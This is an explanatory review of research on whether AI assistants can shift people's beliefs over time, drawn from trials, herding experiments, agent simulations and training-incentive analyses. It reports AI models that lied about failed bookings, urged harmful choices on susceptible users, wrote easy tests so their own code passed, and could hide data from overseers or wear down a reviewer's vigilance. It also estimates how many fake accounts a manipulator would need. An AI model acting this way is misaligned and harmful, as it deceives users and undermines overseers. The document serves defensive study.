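After four weeks, people who had used the friendlier versions scored 4.9 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, on the belief that AI systems are really conscious than people who had used the colder ones. In the single-conversation trial, the difference was 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. The friendlier versions also raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points after four weeks. After one conversation, the increase was 1.3 points, which was also not significant.

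So repeated contact changed a general belief that one conversation had left unchanged a month later. How it did so is unclear. A single conversation may have no effect on beliefs about consciousness, so that only repetition works. Or it may have a small effect that fades within a month, while conversations every weekday keep renewing it. Kirk and colleagues could not tell which was true because they questioned the single-conversation group only once afterwards. They also recruited people for both trials from the same pool but did not randomly assign them to one or the other. Either way, someone who wanted to change this belief would do better with a month of conversations than with a single conversation.

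In the same trial, different effects changed differently over time. People's view of the AI as a friend or a tool formed within the first week and then barely changed. Their sadness when conversations ended rose by about two points a week, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. People found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. The appeal of a friendly manner therefore seems to fade while attachment can keep growing, a difference that a model with one retention rate per person would not capture.

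Frequent use also seems to make people more willing to take an AI's advice. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user. With each session, people felt closer to the chatbot, rated it more competent and useful, told it more about themselves and were more inclined to take its advice.

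Personalisation had much less effect than repetition. People felt no closer to chatbots with a memory, and were at first less inclined to take their advice, perhaps because the familiarity felt intrusive. That gap had narrowed by the fifth day. In a final task, people who had used the chatbot with a memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, but no more of its impossible ones. The small effect fits the earlier finding that tailoring adds little to persuasion in one conversation. However, five days is too short for people to change much, so the study provides little evidence about whether remembering Anna for a year would help an assistant follow her drift.

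Every participant talked to a chatbot, so there was no control group. Some of the increase might reflect practice with the tasks or growing familiarity with the survey questions. About 10% of participants dropped out, and they may have liked the chatbot less than those who stayed.

These studies measured how people feel about an AI and its advice, but neither tested whether the AI could change their minds about a policy. They matter here because people may give more weight to a source they feel close to. If a month of helpful advice led Anna to give the AI more weight, the averaging models imply that the same arguments would move her further. In the experiment on basic income, the covert arguments had an effect of 0.060 SD on people who already trusted the platform and 0.021 SD on those who did not. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance.

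An assistant might also lead people to give less weight to each other. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied AI that flatters people and agrees with them. Their five studies had 3,075 participants, including a representative American sample whom they followed for three weeks. By the end, users were nearly as likely to take personal problems to the flattering AI as to close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. When the researchers offered a choice of styles, most people chose the flattering one because it made them feel understood, although they did not think its advice was better.

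If Anna's assistant had the same effect, her brother would lose influence without anyone arguing against him. But she might still listen to him about trams, because the study concerned personal advice, and people can prefer one source for comfort and another for facts.

In another trial, reported in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, an AI companion, every day for three weeks or to play word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, according to the summary in a review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. A trial of that size could easily miss a small effect, but the result gives some reason to doubt that anyone who talks to an AI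 every day will become attached to it.

The longest study covers about the same period as Anna's story. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users spent less time with other people. But users chose whether to use the service, so unhappy people may have used it more.

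The study also shows that it is hard to keep someone's attention for a year. Of the 439 people who answered the second survey, 108 no longer used chatbots. The rate may have been higher among the 743 who did not answer. A manipulator with a year-long plan should expect to lose a substantial share of its targets before the end, even among people who had once actively used an AI companion.

### What remains untested

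No trial has followed people who regularly discuss one political question with an AI that openly argues for a side. Applying the arithmetic from the covert experiment gives an implausibly large effect. If a weekly overt conversation about basic income moved someone by 0.36 SD each time and weekly retention was 0.84, the effect would settle at about 2.3 SD, enough to move a person from the middle of public opinion to beyond 98% of the population. Later conversations must add less than the first, though nobody has measured how much less, because the AI runs out of new arguments or because the people still unconvinced have good reasons.

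The covert assistant also followed the same instruction for eight weeks, and it had no goal of finding out what each person now thought, deciding which arguments had failed and trying others. The experiment therefore tests whether repeated small pushes add up, but not whether a manipulator can use feedback to correct for drift.

Stronger models might do better on both counts. Most conversations probably used the platform's default model, DeepSeek V3.2, with its reasoning mode turned off. Only 28% of participants ever tried the alternative, Claude Sonnet 5. In a separate test with a single overt conversation about basic income, DeepSeek moved people by 0.56 SD and Claude by 0.82 SD. Claude also argued the assigned side in 53 of 60 simulated openings, compared with 45 for DeepSeek. Velez and colleagues gave both models written instructions but did not train them to persuade, and such training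 can make a model considerably more effective. A more capable system might find opportunities to persuade that these models missed, or create them without appearing to.

No one has tested several channels at once, either. In the covert experiment, everyone saw the same story in the news digest, whichever side the assistant argued. A company that controlled an assistant could also choose the stories, select the search results and edit what users wrote to their friends. Each of these might have a small effect, but together they would reach Anna even in weeks when she never mentioned trams. She would also find the same claims in places that looked independent. Using more channels would, however, leave more evidence for someone to find.

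Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later to measure how much of the experiment's two main effects remained, but they cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. There is therefore no estimate of how much of the overt conversation's 0.36 SD effect lasted a month.

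## Whether groups correct or amplify a planted opinion

If Anna's neighbours appear to have turned against the tram, she may start to doubt it too, even if nobody gives her an argument. A manipulator can create that appearance with invented signatures, votes or accounts. The tactic is old. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* mentions claques (people hired to applaud or heckle in theatres) and shill bidders, who push up auction prices with fake bids. Following a crowd can be sensible, since a full restaurant in an unfamiliar city probably serves good food. But if some people follow a false signal and others then follow them, the faked opinion can become real, which is a social version of self-reinforcing change. If enough people trust their own judgement instead, the group may drift back to where it was. Several researchers have planted false signals in groups to find out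 which happens.

### False popularity in a music market

The sociologists Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts ran a website where visitors could listen to, rate and download 48 unfamiliar songs. Some visitors saw only the songs, and their downloads served as a measure of quality. Others also saw how many earlier visitors had downloaded each song. In an experiment published in 2008, Salganik and Watts waited for a ranking to form and then inverted it in two separate copies of the site. They swapped the positions and download counts of the first and last songs, the second and 47th, and so on. The site then added real downloads to the false counts.

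Bad songs got more downloads after the inversion than they otherwise would have. But the best song recovered, even though visitors had to scroll to the bottom of the page to find it. In one copy of the market, the second half of the visitors who came after the inversion downloaded it 75 times, compared with 74 times for the song that had taken its place. In the other copy, it led by 99 downloads to 58.

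Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed the rest of the data. In 20 of the 24 pairs, the inversion had promoted the worse song. Its lead shrank in all 20, and in most of them the better song had more downloads after the inversion. In the remaining pairs, the worse song was still ahead in total when the experiment ended, although the better one was already more popular with the latest visitors. The better songs in these pairs would probably have recovered too, but the experiment was too short to be sure.

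An earlier version of the market, with 14,341 participants and no false counts, suggests why. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) found that download counts influenced which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. A false count could therefore get a bad song more listeners without making them like it.

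The order of the songs also mattered. In one experiment with the earlier market, the songs appeared in random order. Van de Rijt found that the average correlation between songs' popularity and quality rose from 0.63 in the first half of the downloads to 0.78 in the second, about as high as it would have been without social influence. When the site listed the songs by popularity, the correlation rose only from 0.57 to 0.66, and it fell in one of the eight copies of that market. Putting popular songs at the top seems to slow correction, because fewer people try the others.

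Anna can judge a song in three minutes, but she can't try a tram line before the city builds it. If the assistant misled her about the tram's popularity, she would have less independent evidence to check the claim against.

### A single false vote

In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested a much smaller signal, a single false vote. For five months they worked with a news site where users vote comments up or down. They randomly gave 4,049 of 101,281 new comments a false upvote and 1,942 a false downvote, and left the rest alone.

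The next person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32% more likely than usual to vote it up. The effect lasted, and these comments ended with an average rating 25% higher than the control group's. False downvotes attracted further downvotes, but even more upvotes from people who apparently thought the comment deserved better. On average, these comments ended with about the same rating as the control group's because, as Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, some users copied the false downvote while others corrected it. The researchers found little evidence that the false votes attracted a different kind of voter. Similar groups of users cast a larger share of upvotes, so at least part of the effect was a change in their judgements.

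The false upvotes caused herding in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not economics, IT, general news or entertainment. Nobody knows why, though the economist Matthew Jackson suggested to MIT News that herding might depend on how subjective or emotional a topic is. Watts questioned whether the difference between the effects of upvotes and downvotes would appear elsewhere, since this site's users might have been generous.

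A later experiment supports Watts's doubt. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) cast random votes on 93,019 Reddit posts and 96,486 comments and checked their scores four days later. Users did not correct the false downvotes.

| False vote | Comments in the 2013 experiment | Reddit posts | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upvote | +25% | +11% | No significant change in the average |
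| Downvote | No significant change | −5% | −37% |

A few posts and comments had scores in the thousands, which makes the averages unreliable, but the same effects were significant after Glenski and Weninger removed the top 1%. They had expected immediate votes to influence posts more than votes cast up to an hour later, but generally found no significant difference, according to Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*.

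The two sites' designs may explain part of the disagreement. The site in the 2013 experiment ordered comments by time, so users could still find a comment after a false downvote. Reddit ranks comments by score and shows only the top 200 by default, so fewer people see a downvoted comment and can correct the vote. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because Reddit's ranking should also have helped comments with a false upvote.

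Upvoting a comment takes almost no effort, and people may do it without changing their minds. These experiments are therefore better evidence that a manipulator can change which opinions look popular than that it can change what people believe.

### How large a committed minority must be

A manipulator could also keep supplying the signal by adding members who never change their opinion, such as fake accounts. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues measured how many such members a group needs before the rest give in. They assigned 194 people to ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed both the same photograph of a face. Each person typed a name for it, earning money if the two names matched and losing money if they didn't. Every group soon agreed on a name.

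The researchers then added members who always used a different name. In the five groups where this committed minority made up less than 25% of the members, an average of 6% of the others were using the new name by the end. The largest of these minorities was 21%. In the other five groups, where the minority made up 25% to 31%, 72% to 100% of the others adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more person than the minority that failed.

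A simplified version of the model that Centola and colleagues used shows why the change is so sudden. In this version, people remember their last 12 partners, use whichever name most of them used, and choose at random if there is a tie. If 21% of the group is committed to the new name, about 1.5% of the others will switch because they happen to encounter it often enough. This makes the new name slightly more common, so a few more people switch, but the total stops growing at about 2%. If 25% is committed, about 3% switch at first, which makes the new name common enough to raise the total to 5%, then 7%, and so on until almost everyone uses it.

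The threshold depends on the setting, and Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal value. Earlier models and case studies had suggested values from 10% to 40%. In Centola and colleagues' model, the threshold rises when people remember more of their past encounters, and rises slightly when they prefer the old convention. The experiment's ten groups are also too few to locate the threshold precisely.

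The groups in the experiment were probably easier to change than a city debating a tram would be. Neither name for a face is better than the other, so participants had no reason to defend the old one except that using it earned them money. Anna doesn't earn anything by agreeing with whoever she meets. The result applies better to habits that people follow because others do, such as which opinions they consider acceptable to express in a neighbourhood chat group. A quarter of the city's 200,000 voters is 50,000 people, but a manipulator would need only ten fake accounts to make up a quarter of a 40-member chat group.

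### Simulated discussions with coordinated AI agents

Nobody has published an experiment that puts coordinated AI accounts into a real community and follows its opinions for months. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated one in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*. They created 200 "human-like" agents by giving language models profiles of real Reddit users. Each profile included the user's initial position on a subject and how much that position had varied in the past. They then added 80 AI agents, 29% of the total, that always argued against the initial majority. The agents replied to each other's posts for 50 rounds, while another language model classified the position each post took.

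The effect depended heavily on the subject.

| Subject | Position the AI agents argued for | Share of human-like agents holding it without AI agents | Share with AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Against | 2.0% | 35.2% |
| Brexit | In favour | 8.0% | 29.5% |
| Abortion | Against | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Feminism | Against | 0.0% | 0.5% |

He and colleagues suggest that opinion is easier to change when consensus is weak, as with capitalism, than when it is strong, as with feminism. Their results don't support this well, because without the AI agents, more of the human-like agents ended up in favour of capitalism (89%) than feminism (80%). Another possible explanation for the difference is that companies train language models to avoid some opinions. A model may readily criticise capitalism but resist arguing against feminism, whichever user it is imitating.

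In further runs on abortion, the researchers varied the number of AI agents and how often they posted. Five or 20 AI agents had no detectable effect on the 200 human-like ones, and an effect first appeared with 40. When 80 agents posted only every eighth round, opinions ended up close to where they would have been without them. Yet in a separate test with 50 human-like agents, one AI agent raised opposition from 10% to 43% when everyone saw its posts, even though it made up only 2% of the discussion, a smaller share than in the campaigns that had failed. Either the number of people who see a message matters far more than the number of accounts that send it, or the simulation gives unstable results.

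In the runs most relevant to drift, the researchers removed the 80 AI agents early. When they removed the agents in round 10, opinions quickly moved back towards the level they would have had without the campaign. When they removed them in round 20, part of the shift remained. When they removed them in round 30, the outcome was statistically the same as if the agents had stayed until round 50. He and colleagues conclude that a shift can become self-sustaining once it has lasted long enough.

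The paper's descriptions of this result differ. The abstract says only that shifts stabilise within a few rounds, and does not mention what happens when the agents leave. A later passage says that opinions "do not revert" after a withdrawal, but gives a remaining effect of only one percentage point for round 10 and 5.5 points for round 30. One point is close to a full return, which fits poorly with "do not revert". The 5.5-point effect is less than half of the 12.5-point effect in the main experiment on abortion, so it is unclear how much of a large shift would last.

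If the researchers measured every outcome in round 50, the comparison is also uneven, because opinions had 40 rounds to recover after the early withdrawal and only 20 after the late one. Some of the apparent persistence could therefore be unfinished recovery, although the fast return after the early withdrawal suggests that 20 rounds might have been enough.

A simulation like this can show that it is possible for a temporary campaign to leave a lasting majority if agents take cues from each other. It can also suggest what to test on people, such as whether there is a point after which ending the campaign makes no difference, and researchers can repeat it without misleading anyone. It can't show how far real people's opinions would move or how many weeks a "round" represents. He et al. found that the agents' posts matched the positions in their profiles fairly well, but a model can imitate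 someone's past posts without responding to an argument as that person would.

The human-like agents also had no experiences outside the discussion, such as changing jobs, talking to a brother or reading a newspaper, so the simulation left out most of the drift that might undo a manipulator's work. Agents based on language models may also share habits that real users don't, such as giving in to a politely worded argument, and these wouldn't average out across 200 agents.

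### When groups correct themselves

Van de Rijt gives a condition for a false majority to last. If a share $p$ of earlier people chose the worse of two options, that option keeps its lead only if later people choose it with a probability of at least $p$. If the majority influences them too weakly to produce that probability, it shrinks.

For example, suppose that only 15% of people would choose the worse option on their own, but 95% of an initial group happened to choose it. If the next group gives equal weight to its own taste and the crowd, 55% will choose it. If the two groups are the same size, their combined share is 75%, so only 45% of the third group will choose it, and its overall share will keep falling.

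Van de Rijt asked 5,068 people to choose between two options in seven areas, including wallpaper, music, imaginary election candidates and environmental measures. Most participants saw false counts that gave the less popular option about 93% of earlier choices. The first hundred people chose the less popular option about half the time, but as real choices accumulated, the more popular option overtook it in all seven areas.

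This kind of correction works only if people have their own evidence and can act on it. In another version of the experiment, participants saw only the options that two randomly selected predecessors had chosen. If both had chosen the same one, the software recorded that choice automatically. The false majority became permanent in two of the seven cases, the election and the environmental measures, because fewer and fewer people saw the alternative. An assistant that chose Anna's news could have a similar effect by leaving out her neighbours who still support the tram.

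"Better" in these experiments means only what most people would choose on their own, which may be wrong. A group that corrects a false signal returns to its members' private opinions, so the correction offers no protection if the assistant has already changed those opinions in separate conversations.

Groups also correct themselves more easily when someone openly disagrees. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, which van de Rijt also reanalysed, participants said which of three lines was as long as a fourth after hearing the answers of several other people, who were working for Asch. Participants answered wrongly 37% of the time when the others all gave the same wrong answer, but only 9% of the time when one of the others gave the right answer. Anna's brother could therefore help by saying in the chat group that he still likes the tram, even if his arguments persuaded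 nobody. But the length of a line is easy to see, and one dissenter might make less difference when people are unsure of the answer.

The group also needs enough time. If people give a weight $h$ to the crowd and $1-h$ to their own opinion, the expected gap between the displayed majority and their real opinion shrinks in proportion to

$$N^{-(1-h)}$$

where $N$ is the total number of responses, including the false ones. Suppose that a website asks residents about the tram, and a manipulator begins with 500 fake responses, 80% of them against it. Left to themselves, 40% of residents would be against. For the displayed share to fall to 50%, the gap must shrink from 40 points to 10. If $h$ is 0.1, this takes about 2,300 responses in total. If $h$ is 0.5, it takes 8,000, and if $h$ is 0.9, it takes more than 500 million, so the vote would come long before the correction.

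People probably give little weight to others' choices in many decisions. In one experiment that van de Rijt reviewed, 62% of people were willing to sign a petition with fewer than 100 signatures, and 67% were willing to sign one with more than a million. But van de Rijt accepts that people who can manipulate popularity signals may profit from a temporary distortion.

A manipulator who keeps adding fake responses can also prevent the correction from finishing. If one in five new responses is a fake one against the tram and $h$ is 0.5, the displayed share $p$ settles where

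$$p = 0.2 + 0.8\,(0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5p), \quad\text{so}\quad p = 0.6$$

Half of the real residents would then say they were against the tram, compared with 40% without the manipulation. If the fake responses stopped, the share against it on the website would slowly return to 40%, provided that residents had kept their own opinions while partly copying the crowd in their answers.

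## What drift means for training and overseeing AI systems

Even if nobody could steer Anna's opinion of the tram for a whole year, her assistant could still learn to manipulate her, because companies can train AI systems on ratings that people give within minutes. When Anna clicks a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, drift has had no time to undo whatever made her click it. She may regret the rating a week later, but the company may already have trained on it.

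Training on ratings is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat the ones with the highest rewards. If flattery or a convenient lie gets better ratings than the truth, training will reinforce it, even if the company doesn't want this and the system has no plan for Anna's future.

### Tracing an incentive to change people

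Researchers use causal influence diagrams to find out whether a training scheme rewards a system for changing people. *Math for AI safety* (2026) defines such a diagram as a network of causes and effects with two special kinds of node. At a decision node, the system chooses an action based on what it observes. A utility node holds a value on which the system is scored. The other nodes stand for everything else that matters, and each arrow stands for a direct influence. Anna's assistant has this chain in its diagram:

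$$\text{message} \rightarrow \text{Anna's belief} \rightarrow \text{Anna's rating}$$

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applies a test to such diagrams. A system can have an incentive to control something only if arrows lead from its action, through that thing, to its reward. Here the path runs through Anna's belief, so the assistant may gain by changing it. If the reward depended only on whether the assistant had filled in her tax return correctly, its messages would still affect her beliefs, but the assistant would gain nothing from that.

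News, friends and a new commute add arrows into Anna's belief without removing the one from the assistant, so drift can weaken the path but can't break it. Drift weakens it most when the reward comes long after the message, and hardly at all when Anna rates the conversation straight away.

Many systems learn a reward function from people's feedback, rather than using their ratings directly. This function is a formula that scores outcomes as people would. Researchers have designed several schemes to stop an agent from tampering with it, but the usual analysis assumes that what people really want stays fixed. If their beliefs can change, an agent could instead influence the people whose feedback trains the function, which is known as belief tampering. The table applies the path test to the main schemes when beliefs can change.

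| What the agent maximises | Path through people's beliefs? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Future reward, scored by whatever function it has learned by then | Yes | It can gain by making people easier to satisfy |
| Future outcomes scored by today's function, while expecting the function to change | Yes | It can gain by stopping people from changing their minds |
| Future outcomes scored by today's function, while planning as if the function will never change | No | It may behave erratically when the function does change |
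| What people really want, inferred directly from their feedback | Yes | It can gain by changing what they want |
| What people would have wanted if the agent had behaved in a fixed, safe way | No | Someone has to predict how their beliefs would have changed |

In the second row, drift itself gives the agent a reason to manipulate. Suppose an AI system runs a company for shareholders who care only about profit. If they learn that the company is contributing to global warming, they will want it to cut emissions and accept lower profits. A system that judges the future by their present wishes would gain by hiding the emissions data, because it expects the shareholders to change its goals once they see the data.

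One proposal is to use people's feedback to train only a new agent, never the one that influenced them. No agent could then gain from the later ratings of people whose beliefs it had changed. Anthropic once did something similar for other reasons, starting each round of an assistant's training with a new model. The method doesn't suit schemes in which a person has to correct the agent during a task, because the agent must finish before its successor can learn from the feedback.

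The proposal also has a limit that the path test doesn't show. If Anna gives a flattering answer five stars, the next agent will learn from her rating to flatter. Starting afresh removes the reward for preparing people to give better ratings later, but all the ratings already obtained through manipulation stay in the training data.

### Models that learned to target susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how training on users' ratings changes a model's behavior in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users. In each round, they collected conversations and trained the model on them, using the best-rated as good examples and the worst-rated as bad ones. The users asked for emotional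 support, help with bookings, advice on risky choices, or opinions about politics.

Harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings within a few rounds. For example, one user wanted a restaurant table for an anniversary, but the reservation system was down. The trained model told him it had booked the table. He couldn't see the error message, so the model could get a good rating before the couple arrived. In other conversations, the model encouraged a recovering addict to take heroin and a transplant patient to skip a dose of essential medicine.

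Most people probably wouldn't reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues also ran a version of the emotional-support setting in which only 2% of users did. The model saw notes on each user's history and character, and it learned to give harmful answers to the susceptible users while behaving appropriately with almost everyone else. When a chef confessed to shouting at his staff and his wife, the model praised his courage in facing the problem if the notes described him as independent, but told him to assert his dominance if they described him as gullible.

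All this happened in training that optimized only one or two steps ahead. The researchers also tried up to ten steps, but the training became unstable and the models did not become much more harmful. Their method handled long conversations badly, so this result doesn't show that training over longer periods is safe. The results from one or two steps do show that a model can learn to manipulate people without being able to steer them for weeks.

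The obvious defences worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety examples helped little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations reduced the problem in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the model from lying about reservations, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking. For example, it told one user who had asked about a film festival that reading subtitles could be tiring. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no change, and none when only 2% of users were susceptible.

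The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated. The researchers decided which users would reward harmful answers, so the results don't show how often real people would. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for a related pattern in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. In the riskiest subject areas, the share of conversations that might disempower users tended to be higher in months when the subject was more popular. This might mean people like such conversations, but the analysis couldn't rule out other explanations.

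### What a shorter horizon can prevent

A developer worried about long-term schemes can train a system to pursue only near-term goals. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this without making the system useless at long tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action partly for the rewards that follow it. Its method rewards each action only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later. Training would then not reward Anna's assistant for preparing her in March for a request in May, unless the overseer approved of the preparation.

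In one experiment, a model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning a reward if the program passed. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so easy that almost any program would pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but wrote programs that did much better on the researchers' hidden tests. However, a system trained this way won't learn good long-term strategies that its overseers don't understand.

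MONA can't stop a system from misleading overseers about the action they are judging, and its developers say it doesn't solve flattery. It therefore provides largely the same protection as drift. Both make it harder for a system to benefit from influence that takes months to work, but do little about a misleading or flattering answer that wins approval immediately.

A short horizon can even make some influence more attractive. Carroll and colleagues (2024) distinguish three effects of lengthening the horizon. A system trained over a longer period can discover kinds of influence that need many steps. It also has more time to make up for any reward it loses while changing someone. But training over a longer period can also account for harm that appears only later. A recommender that looks one step ahead will always choose clickbait if clickbait gets the most clicks now. If it looks further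 ahead, it can learn that disappointed users stop trusting its recommendations. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Drift affects whether a system gains more from changing someone than it loses. Suppose a recommender loses 100 units of engagement by changing a user's tastes, then gains 20 extra units in the first week. If the user retains 90% of the change from one week to the next, the total gain approaches $20/(1-0.9) = 200$ units and exceeds the loss in the seventh week. If the user retains only half each week, the total gain never exceeds 40 units, so a one-off push would be a net loss over any horizon. The calculation changes if the recommender can renew the effect with little further loss, as it could with Bob and his conspiracy theories.

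### Estimating how people would have changed anyway

A developer could also subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a system changes people's beliefs. Drift makes it hard to know how large the penalty should be, because nobody can observe what Anna would have thought without the assistant.

Penalising every change would give the assistant an incentive to stop Anna from changing her mind, even when she has good reasons to. Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a similar problem with systems that keep judging results by a person's original wishes. In their example, a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he still approves of his own unhealthy thinking habits. It then encourages those habits, although he would have come to question them without the chatbot.

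A control group would give a better estimate of the assistant's average effect. If opinions wander randomly with an SD of 14.4 points over a year, as in the earlier model, a 3-point influence is impossible to detect in Anna alone. But a company that randomly assigned about 360 people to each of two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting an average influence of that size at the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the assistant moved only 2% of its users, by 15 points each, the average effect would be 0.3 points, and each group would need about 36,000 people. Users may pass on what the assistant tells them to friends in the control group, which would make its effect look smaller than it is.

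Carroll and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate such effects before releasing a recommender. They trained a model on users' past choices to infer the users' preferences and predict how a different feed would change them. They then rewarded a recommender for choosing items that users would like under three sets of preferences: their current ones, their initial ones, and the ones they would have developed with a random feed. The table shows the results for 1,000 simulated sessions, where higher numbers mean the items suited those preferences better.

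| Preferences used to judge the items | Trained only for engagement | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| With a random feed | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender got about 30% less engagement, but it chose items that users would also have liked without its influence. These results assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the researchers trained and judged the recommenders with their learned model instead, the model still ranked the two correctly. But it gave the one trained only for engagement a total score of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, so an overseer who relied on the model would have underestimated the problem.

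A random feed is also a poor baseline for a chatbot, since nobody wants random answers. In their eight-week experiment, Velez and colleagues used a more practical baseline, the same assistant without the hidden instruction. But this comparison can't detect influence that the ordinary assistant also has. Researchers may also have to show people manipulative messages to learn how they respond, although this is the exposure they are trying to prevent.

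Predicting how one person will respond is difficult even over a few minutes. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations, the researchers gave GPT-4o a hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on AI or less worried about privacy. People's agreement with a related statement rose by an average of 3.3 points out of 100, but individual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points. Four language models then read the conversations and predicted the changes. Their predictions correlated with the real changes at 0.38 to 0.46, so they accounted for at most about a fifth of the variation. Information about people's backgrounds and personalities improved the predictions of only one of the four. Newer models might do better, but no model could predict any variation that comes from people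 answering inconsistently.

Overseers could avoid the baseline problem by checking what a system does instead of how people change. Akbulut and colleagues measured how often their model used manipulative tactics separately from the effect on participants. A lie about a booking is wrong whether or not the user believes it. But these checks measure influence poorly. Shen and colleagues scored their conversations with nine existing measures of manipulation, dishonesty and persuasiveness, and only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with how much people changed, with a correlation of 0.14.

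### Rewarding a system as if it had changed nobody

Farquhar and colleagues proposed a method called path-specific objectives in 2022. The developer decides which parts of the world are "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what they should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating them, as with political beliefs. Training then calculates the reward as if the system's actions had not affected the delicate parts, rather than penalising influence.

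The researchers illustrate this with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short one 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent could push them into a river. Ordinary training teaches it to push. A path-specific objective scores the short path as if the person were still there, so pushing earns nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, though, the agent will use the short path. Similarly, an assistant trained this way could respond to Anna's new commute but would gain nothing by changing her opinion of trams.

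The agent may still change people as a side effect, so the method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that influence without a motive is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily for someone who knows where to press but stays shut for someone who fumbles at random. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people can think critically and face influences from many directions.

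This resembles the argument that drift and other people protect Anna, and it fails in the same way if change reinforces itself. The researchers found such instability in their simulation of a recommender, where users became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed the change in users' preferences but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some change. The researchers note that a single example can show that a system is unstable, but stability is hard to prove.

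The method also requires someone to separate delicate beliefs from the rest. Anna's view of the tram depends on her beliefs about its cost, her trust in the council and her plans for the next few years. An assistant that helps her with budgeting has to affect some of these.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) compared eight possible goals for a system whose users can change, including several of those above. Each goal either left room for unwanted influence or could make the system so cautious that it did nothing. Their most cautious proposal lets a system act only if every version of the person it could bring about would judge the result at least as good as inaction. An assistant following this rule could still correct Anna's train times, but it might have to avoid discussing the tram at all, because an Anna who supports the tram and an Anna who opposes it would disagree about which arguments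 she should hear.

### How long influence must last to do harm

Some harm requires only one approval, such as a user rating an answer, an engineer accepting code or a manager agreeing to release a new model. The influence may need to last only a few seconds, so drift gives almost no protection against it.

Fresh reviewers help more. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotators who judge it, so it can't exploit their individual weaknesses as it can with users. It can still learn tricks that work on most people. If a misleading answer fools 30% of reviewers and their mistakes are independent, it will fool both reviewers in a pair only 9% of the time. But if it fools people because the transcript doesn't show that a booking failed, a second reviewer with the same transcript will make the same mistake. A second reviewer therefore helps most when they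 have different information, such as the system's error log.

Delaying feedback helps when the truth comes out by itself. If the company asked the couple to rate their booking after the anniversary, the assistant would no longer gain by lying about it. But if they kept using the assistant in the meantime, it would have a reason to influence them until they gave the rating. A reviewer who had never talked to the assistant could judge the outcome instead. Rewarding outcomes would still be risky. The MONA paper found that a system could learn multi-step cheating again when the overseer's approval depended on outcomes.

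Other harm requires continued trust. For example, an engineer who supervises an AI agent every day may gradually stop checking its work. This takes weeks or months, so her beliefs have some time to drift. She may read about another system's failures or have a bad week with her own. But the agent can renew her trust by doing useful work, which it has to do anyway, so drift protects her much less than it would against a stranger. A waiting period adds little protection if she keeps working with the agent throughout.

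Replacing the reviewer regularly should help more, because the agent would have to earn each new person's trust. Attachment was still growing at the end of the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, so it might be worth replacing reviewers after less than a month. But new reviewers know less about the agent's normal behaviour and may miss a gradual change that an experienced one would notice. Having an experienced reviewer regularly consult someone who doesn't use the agent would keep that experience and add a view the agent had not influenced.

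Drift protects people most against harm that requires changing their values, because the change has to survive months or years of other influences. It protects them least when a system stays in their lives and affects what else they see. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a personalised system might gradually shift people's preferences in commercially or politically useful directions while appearing to serve their wishes. The paper calls this "preference laundering" and presents it as a risk rather than a measured effect.

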